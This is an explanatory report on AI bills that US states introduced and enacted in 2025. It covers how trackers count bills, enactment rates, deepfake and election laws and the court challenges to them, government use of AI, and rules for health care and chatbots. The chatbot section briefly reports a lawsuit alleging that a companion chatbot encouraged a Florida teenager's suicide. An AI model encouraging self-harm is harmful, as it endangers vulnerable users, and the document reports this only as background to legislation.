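# State AI bills introduced in the United States in 2025

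## How the 2025 bills were counted and sorted

In 2025, lawmakers in all 50 US states introduced bills on artificial intelligence. Some would punish people who make deepfakes, which are AI-made or AI-altered media that show a real person doing or saying something they did not. Others would require companies to tell customers when they are talking to a chatbot, limit how state agencies use AI, fund AI courses in schools, or create a committee to study AI. Broad counts range from about 1,000 to 1,200 bills, and roughly one in eight became law.

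Congress did much less. By August its only major AI-specific law dealt with sexual deepfakes, according to *Deepfake Legislation in 2025 Dominates State AI Bills Signed into Law* by MultiState, a government-relations firm that tracks state bills for its clients. PYMNTS reported that Chelsea Canada of the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), which does research for the legislatures and represents them in Washington, called the lack of movement in Congress a key driver of the states' activity.

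The totals come from trackers, which are running lists of bills on one subject. Each organisation that keeps a tracker sets its own rules for which bills to include. For the same year, one organisation lists 210 AI bills and another lists 1,208, partly because they define an AI bill differently and partly because of the way legislatures work.

### From filing to law

The Washington State Legislature describes a typical route in *How a bill becomes a law*. A member files the bill in the House or the Senate, sometimes in the month before the session opens. Chamber leaders send it to a committee, which may pass it, write a new version, reject it or take no action. A rules committee then chooses which bills reach the floor, and it too may take no action. On the floor, members debate and amend the bill at its second reading and vote on it at the third. The bill then goes through the same steps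 in the other chamber. If the second chamber changes the text, the first has to agree to the changes, or members of both can meet in a conference committee to settle on one version.

Finally, the governor may sign the bill or veto all or part of it. Two-thirds of both houses can override a veto. If a Washington governor does nothing, the bill becomes law after five days, or after 20 if it arrives at the end of the session, not counting Sundays. MultiState's *2026 Legislative Session Dates* counts eleven states with a "pocket veto", where a bill can fail because the governor does not act on it. In New York, an unsigned bill becomes law after ten days while the legislature is in session, but fails after 30 days once the legislature has adjourned for the final time, according to the New York City Bar Association's *New York State Legislative Process*.

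A bill counts as introduced from the first step, and most get little further. They usually stall in a committee or on a calendar until the session ends rather than losing a vote, so it is hard to say when they failed. NCSL lists these bills as "pending", whether they never had a hearing or came close to passing.

The number of laws counted depends on whether a bill is counted when the legislature passes it or when the governor signs it, which can be months later. New York's RAISE Act is a safety law for frontier models, the largest and most capable general-purpose AI systems. The legislature passed it before its June recess, but the governor still hadn't signed it in late November, when MultiState published *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025). The firm added it to its total only at the end of the year. Analysts who treated passage by both chambers as enactment had already counted it in October.

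### Calendars, carried-over bills and companion bills

State legislatures meet on very different schedules. According to NCSL's *2025 Legislative Session Calendar* (2025), Virginia's regular session ended on February 22 and Wyoming's on March 6, while California's ran to September 13. Nine legislatures, including New York's and Pennsylvania's, meet throughout the year. Many others stop accepting new bills early. MultiState's *2025 Legislative Session Dates* lists filing deadlines of January 23 in Hawaii, February 21 in California and March 14 in Texas. A tracker read in spring will therefore include many of the year's bills but few of the laws enacted that year. Special sessions can add more bills and laws later. Colorado's legislators returned from August 21 to 26 to deal with the budget and AI, and postponed the start of the state's 2024 AI law.

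Some bills also belong to more than one year. New Jersey and Virginia ran two-year sessions across 2024 and 2025, so a bill from 2024 could still pass in 2025. MultiState's list of 2025 laws includes two Virginia measures that the governor signed in 2024. Most other states started a two-year session in 2025. According to MultiState's tracker page, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*, 44 states begin the second year of a session in 2026. An unfinished bill from 2025 carries over in 23 of them, but in the other 21 a legislator has to refile it, and it will then appear in the 2026 total as a new bill.

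Companion bills, which are matching bills in the House and Senate, cause a different problem. They let both chambers work on a proposal at the same time and give it a second chance if one version fails. Paul Barnes of BillTrack50, a bill-tracking service, asked the legislatures about their practice. His table in *Which State Legislatures Allow Companion Bills?* shows 38 states that allow them without reservation and six that don't, including Connecticut and Utah. Tennessee requires a companion for every bill, while Nebraska can't have companion bills because it has only one chamber.

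A proposal introduced in both chambers can add two bills to the count of introductions, but the number of laws it can add depends on the state. New York's legislature substitutes one chamber's version for its "same-as" partner before the final vote, so a single text goes to the governor. In Rhode Island, two identical bills can both become law.

### What each tracker includes

MultiState casts the widest net. Its clients care about AI bills for different reasons, and the firm adds up what it follows for all of them across dozens of subtopics. Its total takes in budget items, study committees, autonomous vehicles and facial recognition along with the rules for chatbots and generative AI that most readers would expect. The year-end figures, in MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy*, are 1,208 bills and 144 laws. (The firm's tracker page has 145.)

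Governing reported that the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) counted 53 jurisdictions with AI legislation in 2025: the 50 states, Puerto Rico, the Virgin Islands and Washington, D.C. NCSL's list also includes resolutions, which a chamber adopts without making law. *AI Legislation Trends Across the States* (2025), a set of NCSL slides from September, includes a Pennsylvania House resolution on AI and copyright, and a map in it groups "enacted or adopted" measures together.

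NCSL's totals grew a great deal over time. An early version of its summary, preserved in beSpacific's *Artificial Intelligence 2025 Legislation*, gave a total of at least 550 bills. Later in the year, Canada cited roughly 1,000 bills and about 100 laws, which NCSL placed in 38 states. Later still, an NCSL associate told an Arizona House committee of "over 1,200 bills" and of adoptions in roughly 45 states, according to Citizen Portal's *NCSL policy associate briefs Arizona committee on surge of state AI laws*. That page is a machine-written summary of the meeting, so the figure of 45 states is somewhat uncertain. If it is right, resolutions may account for part of the rise from 38.

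The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a non-profit that works on privacy and data policy, made a narrower count, covering only bills that could affect companies that build or use AI. *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025) identifies 210 such bills in 42 states. It leaves out bills that mention AI in passing, changes to criminal statutes, and bills on elections, housing, agriculture, public education and workforce training. It includes bills on government use where the rules would probably affect private vendors.

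Other organisations fall in between or count something else:

- Dawson, Desouza and colleagues (2025), in *How different states are approaching AI*, used a tracker at the Brookings Institution, a think tank, which had 260 measures from 47 states by June 27. A footnote in their article warns that criteria differ from tracker to tracker.
- The Transparency Coalition (2025), an advocacy group concerned with AI's harms to children and consumers, followed nearly 600 bills in 45 states and counted 73 laws in 27 states.
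- Babwah Brennen, Mohammed and colleagues, in *State Technology Policy Report 2025*, counted laws only. Their team at New York University (NYU) found 159 on AI, more than MultiState did.
- The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, follows only bills that would govern private companies' AI across many sectors at once. A bill on AI in hiring or in state agencies falls outside its tracker, however strict. The IAPP also marks voluntary and mandatory requirements alike, so its entries reveal little about how demanding a bill is.

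| Tracker | What it includes | Date of count | Introduced | Enacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiState | Anything AI-related, broadly defined | August 2025 | 1,080 | under 11% |
| MultiState | Same | November 21, 2025 | 1,136 | 136 |
| MultiState | Same | End of 2025 | 1,208 | 144 |
| NCSL, via PYMNTS | AI bills and resolutions, including D.C. and territories | Later in 2025 | about 1,000 | about 100 |
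| NCSL, via Citizen Portal | Same | Later briefing | over 1,200 | roughly 45 states |
| FPF: Gluck and colleagues | Bills that could affect private companies' AI | October 2025 | 210 | 20, nine of them unsigned |
| Brookings: Dawson and colleagues | AI-related measures | June 27, 2025 | 260 | 22 |
| Transparency Coalition | AI-related bills | Late October 2025 | nearly 600 | 73 |
| NYU: Babwah Brennen and colleagues | AI laws only | 2025 | no count | 159 |
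| IAPP | Cross-sector bills governing private companies | 2025 | no total | no total |

The date of each count explains only part of the spread. MultiState's total rose by 128 bills, or 12%, between August and the end of the year, although most legislatures had already adjourned by August. Some of the added bills were new filings in chambers still sitting, and the firm probably also added older bills late. This increase is small compared with the gap between Brookings's 260 bills in June and MultiState's 1,080 in August, which must come mostly from different rules about which bills to include.

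### The enactment rate

The enactment rate is the number of bills enacted divided by the number introduced, and it is meaningful only when both counts come from the same tracker. MultiState's final figures give a rate of 144 / 1,208, or 11.9%. The firm's November report prints "10%" next to 136 laws and 1,136 bills, but those counts give 12.0%. Comparing the printed 10% with the final 11.9% would wrongly suggest that the rate rose at the end of the year. MultiState puts the average enactment rate for state bills on all subjects at less than 15%.

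New York's companion bills lower the figure slightly, because MultiState merges them in its list of laws but counts them separately among the introductions. A New York proposal that passes can therefore count as two bills and one law. If *p* is the number of New York pairs among the 1,208 bills, the rate per proposal is 144 / (1,208 − *p*). With 100 pairs, a number chosen only for illustration, it would be 13.0%. Companion bills in other states complicate the calculation further. Some 2025 bills may also pass in 2026 in states that carry bills over, and a 2025 rate can't include them.

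Gluck and colleagues put FPF's enactment rate at about 9%, lower than MultiState's, but the 20 enacted bills and the 210 total bills behind that figure do not cover the same kind of bill. The 210 include bills that set no obligations for industry, about 24% of the set, while the 20 exclude measures that deal solely with government use. Dividing the 20 by the roughly 160 bills that do set obligations gives 12.5%, which is close to MultiState's rate.

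FPF's definition of "enacted", by contrast, raises the rate, because it includes bills that had passed both chambers and were waiting for a signature. Nine of the 20 were in that position in October. Three of those nine, California's SB 7, SB 11 and AB 1064, are absent from MultiState's November list of new laws with duties for developers (organisations that build AI systems) and deployers (organisations that use them in their business), so they evidently never became law. Without them the rate is 17 out of 160, or 10.6%.

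The Transparency Coalition's figures also come to about 12%, from half as many bills as MultiState counted. Brookings counted 22 out of 260, or 8.5%, but its count stopped in June, when many bills were still pending.

### How sorting changes the leading subject

What were the bills mostly about? Three teams started from NCSL's list and arrived at three different answers.

NCSL staff could give a bill several labels. The September slides show 17 labels used 2,223 times in total, or a little over two per bill if NCSL's list then held about 1,000 bills. The most common label was "private sector use", with 475 uses, far more than the 251 for "government".

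FPF's answer is health care. In a supplement of charts, Gluck and colleagues divided 1,033 bills from NCSL's list into 18 categories. The categories' shares total 97.4%, so each bill seems to be counted only once, with a small remainder missing. The table below gives approximate numbers of bills, calculated from those percentages.

| Subject | Bills with this label, NCSL | Share of 1,033 bills, Gluck and colleagues | Approximate number |
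|---|---|---|---|
| Private sector use | 475 | 10.5% | 108 |
| Government use | 251 | 12.5% | 129 |
| Criminal use | 195 | 8.8% | 91 |
| Education use | 165 | 10.6% | 109 |
| Health | 152 | 13.3% | 137 |

The number of bills under private sector use falls by more than three-quarters between the two columns, while the number under health barely changes, because the categories overlap. Samantha Lattof, a science policy fellow on the nonpartisan staff of Colorado's legislature, studied 247 bills on AI and health that NCSL had listed from 2023 to 2025. In Lattof (2026), *State Legislative Trends in Artificial Intelligence and Health (2023-2025)*, 214 of these bills carry NCSL's health label and 148 its private-sector label, so at least 115 must carry both. A bill on how insurers use AI to deny claims, for example, would likely carry both. If it could have only one category, it would probably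 be counted under health, even though it also regulates private companies.

A third count, *Mapping State AI Regulation in 2025* (2026) by a student team at the Public Utility Center, University of Florida, sorted a preliminary set of NCSL's bills by the purpose of the rules and recorded the field of application separately. "Public-sector governance" was the largest theme, with 223 bills, followed by consumer protection with 113. The 223 include 46 bills on education and 19 on health, which other schemes could have classified elsewhere. None of the five largest themes is the private sector as such; duties for companies are spread across consumer protection, transparency and child safety.

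Of the three counts, NCSL's 475 is the best estimate of how many bills would affect private companies, because it includes bills that also concern hospitals or schools. It can't be used to calculate shares of the total. MultiState avoids part of this problem by sorting only the bills that became law, and by grouping them according to what they do. Deepfakes are the largest group in that count.

A bill can also affect companies without setting obligations for them, and most state AI bills in 2025 would have set none. FPF's supplement divides NCSL's bills into 295 that would set obligations for industry (30.1%) and 685 that would not (69.9%). These add up to 980, though the chart's title refers to 1,033 bills. Depending on how many of the missing 53 would set obligations, the true share is between 28.6% and 33.7%. FPF's own list contains far fewer bills with obligations, roughly 160, as one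 would expect given that it excludes housing, elections and criminal law.

All three sorts depend on NCSL's data, and Lattof found weaknesses in it. NCSL appears to have assigned its labels from the names and summaries of bills, so a search for health bills misses some that matter. Colorado's 2024 AI law covers automated decisions about health care, among other things, but its title and summary do not mention health, and NCSL did not label it a health bill. The search also wrongly included a 2023 Texas bill that dealt with school health and, separately, with AI in grading. A budget bill that mentions AI once counts as much as a bill that regulates only AI.

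Lattof's list of successful bills on AI and health includes Arizona's HB 2175, which stops insurers from denying certain claims until a medical director has reviewed them individually. The final text does not mention AI because lawmakers removed the AI provisions before the governor signed it, as MultiState reported in August. There is a case for keeping the bill on the list, since it began as an attempt to restrain insurers' use of AI and may well have that effect, but a count of laws that mention AI would have to leave it out.

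Searching a bill's full text avoids relying on summaries. The *U.S. State AI Policy Tracker*, from the University of Denver's Center for Analytics and Innovation with Data, searches bill titles and, where it has them, full texts for about 128 patterns. It separates "core" bills, whose main subject is AI, from "adjacent" bills, which treat AI as a tool or concern within another field, such as a health bill that regulates diagnostic software. This method also produces false matches. When the Denver researchers checked their patterns against about 650 bills they had coded by hand, they dropped 36 patterns, including the words "data", "bias" and "temperature", which appear in many bills unrelated to AI.

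## Deepfakes, elections and government use

Nearly half of the AI laws that states enacted in 2025 deal with deepfakes. MultiState divided its 144 laws into four groups.

| Group | Laws | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes | 67 | 47% | Texas SB 441: crimes, lawsuits and removal of sexual deepfakes |
| Mandates on public bodies only | 22 | 15% | California SB 524: police must disclose AI-written reports |
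| No mandates | 27 | 19% | Mississippi SB 2426: a task force to study AI |
| Mandates on private developers or deployers | 28 | 19% | California SB 53: safety reports from frontier developers |

About four in five of the laws (116 of 144) therefore put no specific duty on AI companies, though the true share is slightly lower because some deepfake laws also bind companies. In its November report, MultiState classed Texas SB 441 as a deepfake law, although it requires websites to remove certain images. It classed two other laws on sexual deepfakes, Texas HB 581 and California AB 621, as private mandates.

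The 27 laws without mandates include some that set up study groups and Connecticut's SB 1377, which allows companies to test autonomous vehicles. In August 2025, Dawson and colleagues counted 34 states that were studying AI, 24 through a special group and ten through a standing legislative committee. Many of these groups must recommend rules for state agencies' own use of AI, according to *Patchwork or Consensus?*, Hayden's 2026 memo for the Institute for Family Studies.

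### Deepfakes

Deepfake bills passed far more often than other AI bills. By August, MultiState had counted 1,080 AI bills, including 301 on deepfakes, and 68 of the deepfake bills (23%) had become law. Fewer than 11% of all AI bills had passed, so at most 50 of the other 779 (about 6%) had become law. The year-end count of deepfake laws was 67, one fewer than in August, even though states kept enacting AI laws in the fall. MultiState probably moved a few laws, such as HB 581, to the group with private mandates.

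MultiState calls deepfakes, especially sexual ones, an easy target for lawmakers. Bills with sponsors from both parties became law more often than those with sponsors from only one. Ballotpedia's *State of Deepfake Legislation 2025 Mid-Year Report* (2025), which covers the year through July 10, lists 106 bipartisan deepfake bills, 30 of which (28%) became law. The rate was 11% for bills sponsored only by Democrats (15 of 141) and 16% for bills sponsored only by Republicans (14 of 88). Of the 64 deepfake laws Ballotpedia counted, 42 dealt with sexually explicit material. The number of states with a law on that subject rose from 32 to 45 in about six months.

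Legislators have three main tools against sexual deepfakes. They can make it a crime to produce or share them, let the people depicted sue, and require websites to take the images down. Texas used all three in one law, *S.B. No. 441*, which took effect on September 1, 2025.

Texas already made it a crime to produce or share sexual deepfake videos made with intent to deceive. SB 441 extends the crime to photographs and other images and removes the intent requirement. Knowingly producing a sexual deepfake, or distributing one electronically, without the consent of the person depicted is a misdemeanor, or a felony if that person is under 18 or the offender has a previous conviction. Consent counts only if the person depicted has signed a plain-language agreement that describes the deepfake. Labeling the image as fake is no defense, presumably because a sexual deepfake can humiliate someone even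 when viewers know it is fake. The law also makes it a crime to threaten someone with a deepfake in order to coerce, extort, harass or intimidate them.

A company whose AI tool produced the image has a defense if its terms of use forbid such images, users have to accept those terms before getting access, and the company has taken technical steps to prevent the images, such as filtering the tool's output.

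The person depicted can sue anyone who made, requested, shared or promoted the image without consent and with intent to harm them. They can also sue the owner of a "nudification" app, an AI tool designed and marketed mainly for making such images. Websites and payment processors are also liable if they recklessly help someone make or share the images for money and they knew, or recklessly ignored, that the person had not consented. Victims can sue under a pseudonym, and they have ten years from the day they discover the image or turn 18, whichever is later.

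Under the removal rule, anyone who owns a website or app, including a social media platform, must provide an easy way to report an artificial intimate image. The owner has 72 hours after a request to take the image down and must make reasonable efforts to find and remove identical copies. An owner who fails to do so owes damages to the person depicted, and the attorney general can ask a court to stop repeat violators. The IAPP noted that the TAKE IT DOWN Act, the federal law on sexual deepfakes, also requires social media platforms to remove such images on request.

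Other 2025 laws are narrower. Colorado's SB 288 lets people sue when someone discloses AI-generated intimate images of them, according to the law firm Steptoe's *2025 State Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2025). Texas's SB 20 makes it a crime to possess, promote or produce obscene images that appear to depict a child, including AI-generated ones.

Two laws apply to the businesses behind the images. Texas's HB 581 requires websites to check users' ages if they have publicly available tools for making sexual material harmful to minors. The tools may use a real person's face and body only if that person is an adult who has consented. The advocacy group Public Citizen called HB 581 the first US law to hold the platform operator liable. California's AB 621 covers companies that keep a deepfake pornography service running and knowingly or recklessly help it spread such material.

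Courts may block laws of this kind. In October 2026 a federal appeals court temporarily blocked Minnesota's 2026 ban on AI-generated fake nude images, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). Elon Musk's company xAI had challenged the ban as unconstitutional.

A smaller group of bills concerns the commercial use of digital replicas, which are AI-generated likenesses of real people. Hayden explains that states have long barred companies from using a person's likeness in advertising without consent. Lawmakers are now extending that protection to AI copies of faces and voices. MultiState found that 22 states considered such bills in 2025 and four enacted them: Arkansas (HB 1071), Montana (HB 513), Pennsylvania (SB 649) and Utah (SB 271).

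A count by Dawson and colleagues contradicts these totals. Using the Brookings tracker, they recorded 53 bills on nonconsensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material, but no laws, by June 27. Steptoe's tracker lists several laws enacted by then. Colorado's SB 288 became law on June 2. Texas's SB 441, SB 20, HB 581 and SB 1621, the last of which covers sexual images of computer-generated children, followed on June 20. Less than two weeks after the Brookings cutoff, Ballotpedia had counted 42 laws on sexual deepfakes.

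The Brookings tracker either recorded signatures late or left these bills out. It listed bills on this subject from only 16 states, while Ballotpedia found deepfake bills of some kind in 46. The higher counts from MultiState and Ballotpedia are the ones to use.

### Election deepfakes

Far fewer bills dealt with elections. NCSL labeled 56 bills as election-related, compared with 195 for criminal use, and some of the 56 may concern other uses of AI in elections. Dawson and colleagues counted 33 bills on elections and again no laws by June 27. That zero is also doubtful, because Ballotpedia had counted eight laws on political deepfakes by July 10, and governors are unlikely to have signed all eight in the 13 days between the two counts.

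The bills either ban the distribution of deceptive deepfakes of a candidate for a set period before an election or allow them with a label saying that AI produced or altered them. In 2025 a Massachusetts bill proposed a ban for the last 90 days before an election, while a New York bill would have required a disclosure in any political communication with synthetic content. Dawson and colleagues expected both bills to die in committee.

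By July 2025, 28 states had a political deepfake law. Most of these states prohibit campaigns from using unlabeled deepfakes near an election. Ballotpedia found that the law applies only within a set number of days of an election in 18 of the states, and that most of the 28 exempt labeled material. Three states banned political deepfakes near elections with no general exception for labeled material.

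Seven states passed their first political deepfake law in 2025, raising the total from 21 in January to 28. The total was still 28 on January 9, 2026, according to Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States, 2019-Present*. More states had acted before the 2024 election. R Street Institute's *Update on 2025 State Legislation to Regulate Election Deepfakes* (2025) counts 16 that approved bills in 2024. The institute, a think tank, also noted little evidence that AI had affected the 2024 campaign as much as people had feared, but lawmakers in 25 states still proposed bills in 2025.

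The preamble to Montana's new law SB 25, *An Act Regulating the Use of Deepfakes in Election Communications*, compares a deepfake to forcing a person to say or do something on video. The law covers AI-generated content that depicts a candidate or party with intent to injure their reputation or otherwise deceive a voter. Campaigns may not run such content in the 60 days before an election unless it carries a disclaimer. People can complain to the Commissioner of Political Practices, and courts can order a campaign to stop and award actual and punitive damages.

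### Election deepfake laws in court

Montana's SB 25 was in federal court by its second year. Dan Bartel, a former Republican state senator, sent out campaign material showing three candidates holding pride flags and wearing buttons with their preferred pronouns, according to KTVQ's *Montana law restricting AI-generated political content heard in federal court* (2026). After a complaint to the commissioner that one mailer was false and illegal, Bartel and his political action committee sued, according to Kiowa County Press' *Digitally altered political mailers spur lawsuit over Montana AI law*.

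On September 16, 2026, Judge Susan Watters ruled that SB 25 probably violates the First Amendment, according to MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026). Lutey (2026) reports in *Federal court blocks Montana’s AI campaign ad law* that the order bars the commissioner and the attorney general from enforcing the law against Bartel and the committee. Other campaigns still have to follow the law.

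Older laws in California and Hawaii have fared worse. In August 2025 Judge John Mendez struck down two California laws on different grounds. One of them, AB 2655, would have required social media platforms to remove deepfakes of candidates close to elections when users reported them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025). Mendez found that it conflicted with Section 230, a federal law that shields online platforms from liability for what users post (The Washington Times, 2025).

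California's AB 2839 banned deceptive AI content about elections in the 120 days before a vote and allowed satire only with a label. Mendez (2025), in *Kohls v. Bonta*, ruled on free-speech grounds for the challengers, who included the satirical site The Babylon Bee. The judge accepted that California has a compelling interest in honest elections, but held that the state could pursue it in ways that restrict speech less. The law both censored and compelled speech, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Parody Labels Law Nixed Because They ‘Kill the Joke’* (2025).

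Hawaii's Act 191 of 2024 banned "materially deceptive" media that could harm a candidate's reputation or chances of winning, or change how people vote. In January 2026, Judge Shanlyn Park found that the law discriminates by content and speaker and restricts protected political speech (The Washington Times, 2026). State and Federal Communications' *Hawaii's Election Deepfake Law Struck Down* (2026) reports that the court permanently blocked the law.

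Minnesota's 2023 law against political deepfakes remains in force for now. It is one of the strictest, requiring a candidate whose campaign breaks it to forfeit the nomination or office, according to Hayden. Mary Franson, a state legislator, asked the courts to suspend it during a lawsuit, but a federal appeals court refused in February 2026 because she had waited 16 months after the law passed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026).

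Musk's social media company, X Corp., also sued Minnesota, arguing that the law conflicts with Section 230. A judge ruled that X could not raise this argument because it had not shown that it was likely to break the law, according to MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*. X amended its case, and the state's attorney general has asked the court to dismiss that version too, according to Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law*.

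Judges in California, Hawaii and Montana all ruled against the state on the free-speech question. An exception for labeled material may not save a law, since Montana's has one and Mendez objected to compulsory labels on satire. These are trial court rulings, however, and California appealed in September 2025. Both sides had filed their main arguments by March 2026, according to HLLI's *Kohls v. Bonta*, a page by the challengers' lawyers. The Ninth Circuit, which is hearing the appeal, also covers Hawaii and Montana, so a ruling on the free-speech question would apply in all three states.

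### Government use

Bills setting rules for state agencies' own use of AI passed at nearly the same rate as deepfake bills. By August, MultiState had counted 64 such bills, of which 13 (20%) had become law, in seven states. The year-end group of 22 laws is larger partly because it includes later ones, such as California's SB 524 from October.

Texas was the most active state. Three of its laws deal with how agencies choose and manage AI, and Steptoe dates all three to June 20:

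- **HB 2818** creates an AI division in the Department of Information Resources. It helps agencies adopt generative AI, particularly to modernize or replace old computer systems.
- **HB 3512** requires AI training for certain employees and officials of state agencies and local governments.
- **SB 1964** requires an inventory, or list, of the AI systems that the state uses. It also provides for a code of ethics for agencies and local governments that buy, build or use AI.

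An inventory doesn't restrict anything by itself, but without one a legislature can't easily tell which systems its other rules apply to.

A fourth Texas law, HB 149, limits what agencies may do with AI. The governor signed it on June 22, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Jackson Walker's overview, *Texas 89th Legislature*. Agencies must tell people when they are interacting with a state AI system. They may not use AI to infringe constitutional rights, or to identify people by biometric data, such as their faces, without consent. The law also prohibits AI systems for government social scoring, which rates people by their behavior or personal traits. The original bill applied many of its mandates to companies, but legislators narrowed them to the public sector. Some duties for companies remain, so MultiState counts HB 149 among the 28 laws with private-sector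 mandates.

Other states concentrated on decisions about individuals. Montana's HB 178 limits how state and local government may use AI and requires agencies to disclose their use of it. According to Dawson and colleagues, a person in a "responsible position" must review certain decisions and recommendations. Virginia's HB 1642 bars officials from basing decisions on pretrial detention, prosecution, sentencing or parole solely on an AI tool's recommendation. Officials can still give the recommendation a great deal of weight, which limits the safeguard.

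Two laws concern police work. California's SB 524 requires police agencies to disclose when AI has written all or part of an official report, and to have a policy on using AI for reports. The disclosure gives defense lawyers a reason to ask which parts the officer wrote. Virginia's HB 2692 bars officers from using fake documents, including AI-generated ones, to get a child to cooperate or confess.

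New York's A 433 requires the state's technology office to keep an AI inventory and bars AI systems from affecting public employees' existing rights under a collective bargaining agreement. Hayden adds that the state may not replace its employees with AI. Hayden also describes two laws that restrict where the government's AI comes from. Kansas's HB 2313 bans state use of AI controlled by a foreign adversary and names the Chinese company DeepSeek. Oregon's HB 3936 bans any foreign company's AI from state devices and networks.

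## Rules for companies in health care, employment, chatbots and frontier models

Of the 144 laws that MultiState counted for 2025, 28 put specific duties on private developers or deployers. In November, when the list had 26 laws, MultiState sorted them by who has the duty and by whether the law applies to AI across the economy (broad) or to a single industry or use (narrow).

| Who has the duty | Broad | Narrow |
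|---|---|---|
| Developers | 4 laws: California SB 53, AB 316 and AB 853; Texas HB 149 | 6 laws, on companion chatbots and on AI in health professions |
| Deployers | 1 law: Utah SB 332 | 15 laws: health care (5), chatbots (3), sexual deepfakes (2), algorithmic pricing (2), schools, utilities and food delivery (1 each) |

New York's RAISE Act is almost certainly one of the two later additions.

Utah's SB 332, the only broad 2025 law for deployers, extends the state's 2024 AI Policy Act to July 2027 but creates no new duties. Under that act, mental health providers and some other licensed professionals must tell people when they are dealing with AI, and businesses such as telemarketers must do so when a customer asks. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Enacted AI Legislation*, another 2025 Utah law, SB 226, narrowed this duty to "high-risk" interactions, in which the AI collects sensitive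 personal information and helps with important decisions, such as financial or medical ones.

California's AB 316 stops a company that built or used an AI system from arguing in court that the AI caused a plaintiff's harm autonomously, but it doesn't require companies to do anything in advance. AB 853 is closer to an ordinary mandate. From 2027, platforms that host generative AI systems may not knowingly offer ones that leave out the hidden markers California requires in AI-generated content.

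Most of the narrow deployer laws address one practice each. Nevada's AB 325 bars public utilities from letting AI make the final decision to cut off service in an emergency. California's AB 578 requires food delivery platforms to let customers reach a person. California's AB 325 and New York's A 1417 target software that helps competitors coordinate prices, though New York's law covers only residential rents.

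The list also leaves out Montana's SB 212, which requires a risk management policy from deployers whose AI controls critical infrastructure. Gluck and colleagues note that a plan prepared under federal requirements is enough. The law also creates a "right to compute", which allows the state to restrict AI only for a compelling reason, so MultiState may have seen it mainly as a law that protects AI companies.

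### Health care

Lattof found 168 bills on AI and health in 36 states in 2025, of which 25 succeeded. By August, MultiState had counted 83 health care bills and nine laws. Some of the gap is due to timing, since California's AB 489 and other laws were enacted in the fall. Most of it probably comes from Lattof's wider definition, which includes any bill on NCSL's AI list with a health label or the word "health" in its title or summary. One of the 25, Rhode Island's H 5985, only adds health software and AI to the definition of "life science" for a government corporation. MultiState's count is the better guide to rules on the use of AI in care. The Brookings tracker listed only 12 health bills and two laws by late June.

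Several of the laws concern utilization review, in which an insurer or its contractor decides whether treatment is medically necessary and therefore whether to pay for it. Maryland's HB 820 prohibits AI from replacing a health care provider's judgment or being the sole basis for denying, delaying or modifying care, and it requires performance reviews and audits of the insurer's tools. Nebraska's LB 77 has a similar "sole basis" rule. Texas's SB 815 is worded more strictly and bars review agents from using an automated decision system to make an adverse determination.

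A "sole basis" rule still allows a reviewer to approve an algorithm's denials with little scrutiny. Arizona's HB 2175 addresses this more directly, although its final text does not mention AI. The medical director who reviews a denial "may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source", which would include an algorithm. Many similar proposals failed. Lattof found that most of the health bills that failed in 2025 also tried to regulate how insurers use AI in coverage or claims decisions.

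Texas's SB 1188 allows doctors and other practitioners to use AI in diagnosis if they tell the patient and check the AI's information before adding it to the health record.

Illinois and Nevada went further on therapy. Under Illinois's HB 1806, licensed therapists may use AI only for "supplementary support", such as preparing client records. They may not let it make independent therapeutic decisions, detect clients' emotions or talk to clients as a therapist would. Companies may not offer AI therapy to the public unless a licensed professional conducts it, although religious counseling, peer support and educational resources are exempt. Gluck and colleagues point out that this may require developers of general-purpose chatbots to add safeguards against people using them as therapists.

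Nevada's AB 406 bars companies from offering AI systems designed to provide mental or behavioral health care, or from claiming that a system can provide it. Licensed providers may use AI for administrative work, but someone must independently review any report it produces. Public schools may not use AI to do the core mental health work of counselors, psychologists or social workers.

California's AB 489 prohibits terms, letters or phrases that falsely imply that an AI system is a doctor or other licensed health care professional, or that its advice comes from one. Oregon's HB 2748 similarly prohibits AI systems from using nursing titles. Neither law prevents a chatbot from giving the same advice without those titles or claims.

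### Chatbots

Legislators were responding in part to lawsuits over companion chatbots, which simulate an emotional relationship with the user. In one, a parent in Florida sued Character.AI after their teenage son took his own life, allegedly with a chatbot's encouragement. Gluck and colleagues counted seven chatbot bills that passed at least one chamber in 2025, five of which became law.

| Law | Chatbots covered | Main duties |
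|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | Companion chatbots, but not customer service bots, video game bots or voice assistants | Disclose that it is AI if a reasonable person could be misled; have a protocol on suicide and self-harm; for minors, give break reminders every three hours and take measures against sexual content |
| New York S 3008-C | AI companions | Make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services; tell users they are not talking to a human |
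| Maine LD 1727 | Chatbots used in commerce | Give a clear notice if a reasonable consumer could take the chatbot for a person |
| New Hampshire HB 143 | AI chat services | Do not knowingly encourage a child toward sexual conduct, drug use, self-harm or violence |
| Utah HB 452 | Mental health chatbots | Disclose that it is AI; do not sell or share identifiable health information; label advertisements |

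Enforcement differs mainly in who can take a company to court. In California, injured users can sue, while in New York, the attorney general can seek civil penalties. From July 2027, operators in California must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention on how they detect and respond to suicidal thoughts.

New Hampshire's law allows criminal penalties and private lawsuits, but it requires proof that the operator knowingly directed the communication to a child and intended to encourage the harmful conduct. That would be hard to prove against a company that only failed to test its product. Utah regulates a product that Nevada largely prohibits, and gives suppliers a defense if they keep proper documentation and have a detailed safety policy.

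### Algorithmic discrimination and employment

No state passed a new algorithmic discrimination law in 2025. The bills mostly followed Colorado's SB 24-205 of 2024, which applied to "high-risk" AI used in consequential decisions, such as those about jobs, education and health care. It required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, and it imposed duties on disclosure, assessments and risk management. A person who received an unfavorable decision could ask for an explanation, correct the data and appeal.

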